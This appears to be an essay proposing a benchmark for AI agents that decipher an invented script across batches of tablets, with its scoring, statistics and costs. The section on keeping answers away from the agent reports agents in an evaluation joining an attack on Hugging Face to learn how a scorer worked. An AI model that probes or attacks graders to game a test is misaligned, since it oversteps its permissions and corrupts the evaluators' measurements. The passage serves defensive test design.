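The agent also needs clues to how the language sounded. In *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (2025), agents had to learn an invented language called Tinkatongue by talking to a bot that understood nothing else. A decipherer has no speaker to question, so the archive has to include the clues. The program therefore applies regular sound changes to its language to produce a related one. The agent receives a glossary of the related language in ordinary letters and a list of the kingdom's towns.

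| Batch | What comes with the new tablets | What the agent can now do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drawings, an editor's transcription and a catalogue of where each tablet was found | Count the signs, read the numerals, find the word for "total" |
| 2 | Lists in which the same words take different endings | Work out which signs share a consonant or a vowel |
| 3 | The glossary and the list of towns | Try the first sounds |
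| 4 | Broken edges that fit older tablets | Correct the origin of one tablet |
| 5 | The editor's corrections, and 12 letters in private ciphers | Correct one sign, and decide which letters it can read |
| 6 | Inventories with many pictures | Check its readings against the pictures |

Each batch has 60 tablets. The tester keeps another 60 as held-out text, which the agent never sees.

The catalogue wrongly lists tablet 17 as coming from the port of Temira instead of the inland town of Sadoki. The tablet opens with a three-sign word, which an agent that trusts the catalogue will read as te-mi-ra instead of sa-do-ki. As on Ventris's grid, the error spreads to other signs in the same rows and columns. In batch 4, the tablet's missing edge turns up with the excavator's label, marked Sadoki, still attached.

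In batch 2, the editor has miscopied a sign on one tablet, writing sign 33 where the drawing shows the similar sign 38. The mistake makes two unrelated endings seem related. An agent can catch it by checking the transcription against the drawing. If it doesn't, it can learn of the mistake from the editor's list of corrections in batch 5.

The private ciphers in batch 5 replace each sign with a different one. They come in three kinds:

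- four letters of 600 signs, each with its own key
- four letters of 40 signs that reuse those keys
- four letters of 40 signs, each with a key that occurs nowhere else

An agent can solve the first eight but not the last four, which are too short. If the language has a redundancy of 2.8 bits per sign, the unicity distance for a cipher of this kind is about 141 signs.

The tester has to make sure the archive can be deciphered. Hong and colleagues wrote a reference solver that reproduced the answer to each of their visual puzzles from the images alone, and they had two experts review every puzzle. An archive needs the same checks after each batch, because the tester must know what the evidence supports at each stage.

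### Own notes against correct notes

The central comparison works like this:

1. At the end of a batch, the harness saves the agent's files and notes and closes the session. *SERO* (2026) describes a similar technique for training agents, which saves a copy of the simulated environment at each step so that a second attempt can start from the same point.
2. A fresh session of the same model receives the agent's own notes and the next batch.
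3. Another fresh session receives a correct set of notes and the same batch.
4. When both have finished the batch, the grader applies their sign tables to the held-out tablets.

The agent works in two sessions, one with its own notes and the other with correct notes. In both, it can consult every tablet released so far and has the same tools and token budget. Only the session with its own notes continues as the main investigation. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the agent's score fell because it relied on its own notes instead of correct ones.

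The correct notes give the best interpretation of the evidence so far, even where later evidence will overturn it. After batch 3, for example, they list te-mi-ra as a plausible reading that rests on one catalogue entry. Naming Sadoki would reveal something that no investigator could have known yet.

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) could give an agent playing three simple games a perfect summary of the current state, a hint about the next step, or both at each turn. This was possible because a program generated the games and could work out the best move at any moment. This is a strong argument for using an invented archive, since nobody can say as exactly what the evidence for Linear B supported in, say, March 1952.

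However, the correct notes also contain findings the agent never made, so an agent that discovers very little will do much better with the notes even if it has forgotten nothing.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The study used 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent could play each world eight times and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. Agents also played with no information, or with a correct note by the world's designer. The scores below run from 0 to 5, and those for the single agent and the chain are averages over the last four plays.

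| Model | No information | Chain of notes | Full history | Correct note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the chain scored 1.19 points less than an agent with the correct note. About 0.64 of that was lost in the notes, and the other 0.55 came from things the model didn't work out even with its full history. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap was 2.67 points, but only about 0.6 of that was lost in the notes. Luna's gap was larger mainly because it was worse at making findings, which a tester couldn't tell from the total gap alone.

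The decipherment test therefore needs a third session, which starts from restored notes. A program takes the correct notes and deletes every finding that the agent's log doesn't show it had made. The gap then splits into two parts:

correct − own = (correct − restored) + (restored − own)

The first part on the right measures what the agent never found, and the second measures what it found but failed to carry forward. The results below are invented and averaged over 40 archives. Each score is the percentage of held-out words read correctly at the end of the following batch.

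| Notes from the end of | Own | Restored | Correct | Never found | Found but lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Batch 2 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Batch 3 | 31 | 42 | 55 | 13 | 11 |
| Batch 4 | 40 | 58 | 70 | 12 | 18 |
| Batch 5 | 46 | 68 | 80 | 12 | 22 |

This agent's own score rises after every batch, so a tester who saw only that column might miss the growing losses. From batch 3 on, the agent misses about the same amount of evidence each time but loses more and more of what it has found. The losses in the last column shouldn't be added up, because an agent that forgets a sign value in batch 2 may still lack it in batch 5. The column also includes harm from false conclusions that the agent wrote down and kept, since the restored notes leave those out. The tester has to read the log to tell forgetting from lock-in.

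### Why the difference could mislead

The correct notes might simply be better written. Liu found that several of the designers' notes stated every rule but didn't help the reference model enough until someone reworded them. Presentation also mattered in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), in which six models took over another agent's unfinished work using either the end of the transcript or an organised summary of the same length. On 739 tasks, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 89.7 to 92.8 with the summary, but Kimi K2's fell from 82.8 to 79.5. A format that suits one model could therefore make that model look better than another at keeping track of a long investigation.

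To control for this, one fixed program should rewrite all three sets of notes in the same template and at roughly the same length, without adding or removing any findings. A few sessions should also start from the agent's unedited notes. If those sessions do much worse than the ones that start from the rewritten notes, the agent recorded its findings but worded them in a way that made them hard to use.

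The template itself can hurt performance. Rakhsha and colleagues noticed that models did worse when the example runs in their instructions were formatted differently from what the models saw during the task. Deleting the history and leaving only a correct summary helped the smaller models but often hurt the larger ones. The decipherment test therefore keeps all the tablets available in its sessions, so the model doesn't have to rely on the notes alone.

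Starting afresh can also help. On the ten worlds where GPT-6 Astra's notes lost the most, Liu gave new agents the complete record of earlier plays, and they scored 0.49 points higher than the agent that had played them all. Every session in the comparison is fresh because comparing a fresh session that has correct notes with the original session would mix the benefit of starting afresh with that of the notes. All sessions should also receive the same account of where the notes came from, because a model might trust its own notes more or less than a stranger's.

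### Six scores

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) advises against judging long tasks only by their final result, partly because this doesn't separate accidental success from reliable work. Completion rates can also obscure a drop in performance. In Liu's study, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the goal in 7 per cent of its later plays in the chain and 15 per cent with its full history. The difference is easy to miss because both rates are so low, but the partial scores show it clearly. The proposed test has six scores and no overall total.

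| Score | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign values | (right − wrong) / signs whose value the evidence can fix | (52 − 8) / 76 = 0.58 |
| Held-out text | different words read correctly / different words in the text | 270 / 450 = 0.60 |
| Forecasts (Brier score) | (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)² | (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.14 |
| Delay in dropping a refuted hypothesis | step of last use − step when the refuting evidence arrived | 1,560 − 1,200 = 360 |
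| Repeated refuted attempts | failed attempts − different failed attempts | 90 − 76 = 14 |
| Refusals | share of insoluble letters refused − share of soluble letters refused | 3/4 − 1/8 = 0.63 |

Lower values are better for the forecasts, the delay and the repeated attempts. A program can calculate all six measures, whereas UltraHorizon needed a language model to grade the rules that agents submitted.

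**Sign values.** If wrong answers carry no penalty, an agent should guess a value for every sign. If wrong values are subtracted from right ones, guessing helps only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. An agent could then leave all the difficult signs blank and still do fairly well, but it would score worse on the held-out text. Even with 90 per cent of the values right, it would read only about 73 per cent of three-sign words correctly if the errors were spread evenly.

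Accounts repeat a few words often, so an agent could score well on the held-out text by learning "total", "sheep" and the names of the largest towns. Counting each word once prevents this. The tester should also exclude any word that occurs on the released tablets, since an agent could enter those as special cases without knowing the values of their signs.

**Forecasts.** After every batch, the agent gives probabilities for a fixed list of statements, such as "signs 14 and 52 share a consonant" or "tablet 17 came from Temira". In the formula, pᵢ is the probability the agent gave, and oᵢ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The example in the table has forecasts of 90, 60 and 20 per cent, and only the first statement is true. An agent that thinks a statement is 70 per cent likely will get the best score on average by saying 70 per cent.

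An agent could improve its score by choosing easy statements, so the tester has to write the list, and should make half of the statements true. If four in five were true, an agent that knew nothing about the script could give every statement a probability of 80 per cent and score 0.16. With an even split, the best score it can get by giving the same answer every time is 0.25.

**Delay.** An agent can seem to drop a wrong hypothesis quickly if it never adopted it, if it drops every hypothesis at the first difficulty, or if it announces that it has dropped te-mi-ra but leaves the three values in its table. The tester should therefore measure the delay up to the agent's last use of the wrong values and report how many agents adopted them at all. If an agent still uses them at the end, its delay counts as at least the remaining length of the run. Each archive should also include a true hypothesis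 that a damaged tablet seems to refute, to catch agents that change their minds too easily.

A test can score how often an agent repeats an earlier attempt. An old attempt can look new if an irrelevant setting has changed, so the grader should compare only the method, the text, the assumed values and any settings that could affect the outcome. The grader should not count random restarts within a single search as repeats. An agent that tries very little will also have few repeats, so the tester should publish the total number of attempts next to this score.

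An agent that refuses every letter scores zero, because it also refuses the eight it could have read. One that refuses every short letter without looking at it scores 0.5, because half of the soluble letters are also short, so a useful score has to be above 0.5. The tester can also ask the agent for two readings that fit the text but differ in meaning. Producing them is better evidence than a refusal alone that the agent knows why it can't choose.

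### Tools, memory and baselines

Every agent should get the same offline computer, with a Python interpreter and a working conventional solver, so that the test doesn't reward agents for rebuilding standard tools.

The memory rules need as much care. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 for 12 hours with three harnesses. The first kept a single session going, the second had the agent set itself a goal and keep it active, and the third repeatedly started a new session that read and updated a progress file. The second and third often did better than the first with the same models, so every agent in a decipherment test needs the same harness. *AstronOS* (2026) compared five strategies for carrying an earlier decision into new sessions and kept the model, tools and scoring the same. But the strategies differed both in what they showed the model and in how they ran, so the experiment could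 only measure each strategy as a whole.

I would use two memory conditions that differ only in whether later sessions can search the full log. In both, the agent writes notes at the end of each batch. Liu's results suggest that access to the log would help. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol's notes lost the most, the ordinary chain scored 1.65. The score rose to 3.47 when the writer of each 300-character note could read the record of all earlier plays. Most of the loss had come from writing each note from the previous one. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help, with a score of 1.57.

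These figures probably exaggerate what a decipherment test would find. Few real agents have to fit their findings into 300 characters, and when Liu raised the limit to 1,500, the ordinary chain scored 3.83. Choosing the worlds with the largest losses also includes some where the loss was large by chance. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points the model had lost.

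The test should also fix the token budget for each batch, though an agent may stop early. A bigger budget doesn't always raise scores. In UltraHorizon's Mystery Grid, GLM-4.5's average score fell from 7.30 with 125 steps to 6.56 with 150.

The test needs three baselines.

- **A conventional solver.** It gets a clean transcription and the glossary, and tries to match words in the two languages. If it reads most of the held-out text, the archive is too easy.
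- **A short run.** The same model receives all six batches at once, with a sixth of the total budget. If it does as well as the long run, then the archive doesn't require a long investigation, however many steps the agent took.
- **Human experts.** They show whether the task is reasonable and how long it takes. A person can't start a new session without remembering the previous one, so for the notes comparison a second expert would have to take over. People may be good at this. Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of players who left each other messages learned new video games about as fast as individuals did, although those players didn't face a new layout each time.

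Before using an archive, the tester can try it on a reference model. Liu admitted a world only if such a model reached the goal in at least eight of ten plays with the correct note and at most two of ten without it, which excluded four of the 60 candidates. A similar rule for archives would exclude those the model can't read even with good notes and those it can read without any. But it would also tailor the test to the reference model's strengths, so the test shouldn't rank that model.

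### How many archives, and at what cost?

The usual standard error of a success rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of independent items. With 40 items and a success rate of 27 per cent, it is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. This is roughly the situation of Visual Cipher Bench. Two agents tested on different sets of 40 would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

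Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula to calculate confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. The formula fails completely when an agent solves all or none of the archives. If the agent solves none of 40, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never succeed. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to about 9 per cent for no successes in 40, and from 16 to 43 per cent for 11.

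Running the test three times on each archive reduces the standard error only a little. If the correlation between runs on the same archive is 0.6, the standard error falls from 7 points to about 6. Treating the runs as independent would understate it as 4. Cutting it from 7 points to 3.5 requires 160 archives.

The notes comparison needs fewer archives because the sessions come in pairs. The tester subtracts one score from the other for each archive and then averages the differences, which reduces the effect of some archives being harder than others. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, their average over 40 archives has a standard error of about 4. The invented loss of 22 points after batch 5 would then be clear, while the loss of 4 points after batch 2 could easily be chance. Li and colleagues paired their scores in the same way. For their coding tasks, they estimated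 the uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, since tasks from the same repository tend to be similar. Archives that share a language family would likewise need to be resampled together.

A full run takes 16 sessions per archive: six for the main investigation, and five each for the correct and restored notes. Forty archives need 640 sessions, which would cost $32,000 per model for one memory condition at an invented price of $50 per session. Running the extra sessions only after batches 3 and 5 would cut the total to 400 sessions and $20,000. The tester should choose those batches in advance, because picking the ones with the largest losses would inflate the result.

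Human experts would cost more to test. If an expert needs two working weeks for an archive and charges $100 an hour, ten archives cost $80,000. That expense would limit the human baseline to a small sample, so the baseline should have wide error bars.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent

An agent that can access the answers doesn't have to decipher anything. The sign table would reveal the solution, but so would the unreleased batches, the held-out tablets, the correct notes and the program that generated the archive.

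A capable agent may also look for weaknesses in the grading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an automated scorer worked.

The tester should keep the answers and the grader on a separate system that the agent can't contact, and copy each batch across only when it is due. Hong and colleagues similarly graded their puzzles in a separate container. Sessions on the same archive must not communicate with each other, because one of them has the correct notes. The agent should receive no scores until the investigation is over, because even a message that a sign table was 60 per cent right would let it improve the table by trial and error.

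The tester should also read some logs of successful runs, because isolation can fail without anyone noticing. A correct table that appears suddenly, with no work leading up to it, would be a warning sign.

### Invented archives and real letters

The main weakness of an invented archive is that a program made it. The scribes' mistakes may all be kinds the programmer thought of, and results on 40 archives from one generator can't show how an agent would do on anything else.

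Disguising a real language, as Bafna and colleagues did, would give more natural grammar, but a capable agent may undo the disguise. Replacing letters one at a time also breaks some sound patterns, such as vowel harmony, the rule in Turkish and some other languages that the vowels in a word must match. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) made artificial homophonic ciphertexts from English and Swedish writing of 1500 to 1899, so the spelling is authentic and the key is known. But that study also trained networks to learn a set of keys that the ciphertexts shared, which suggests that a test whose ciphers are all generated in the same way could be vulnerable to the same approach.

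The proposed test should therefore also include ten bundles of real archival letters, each with a surviving but unpublished key. The tester can release each bundle's letters in batches, as with the tablets. The sign values, the held-out score and the count of repeated attempts work as before. The notes comparison works only in part. The restored notes require only the agent's log and the surviving key, but fully correct notes would require a historian to judge what the letters supported at each stage, and historians might disagree.

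Ten bundles are too few for a reliable success rate. If an agent solved half of them, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points, so the tester should publish the result for each bundle separately. The bundles are mainly useful for checking the results from the invented archives. If an agent reads the tablets but fails on the letters, it may have learned patterns specific to the generator, or it may be bad at reading old handwriting. A correct transcription of the letters would help distinguish these explanations. If it reads the letters but fails on the tablets, it is probably relying on its knowledge of French or Italian and of how diplomats wrote, which would not help with an invented language.
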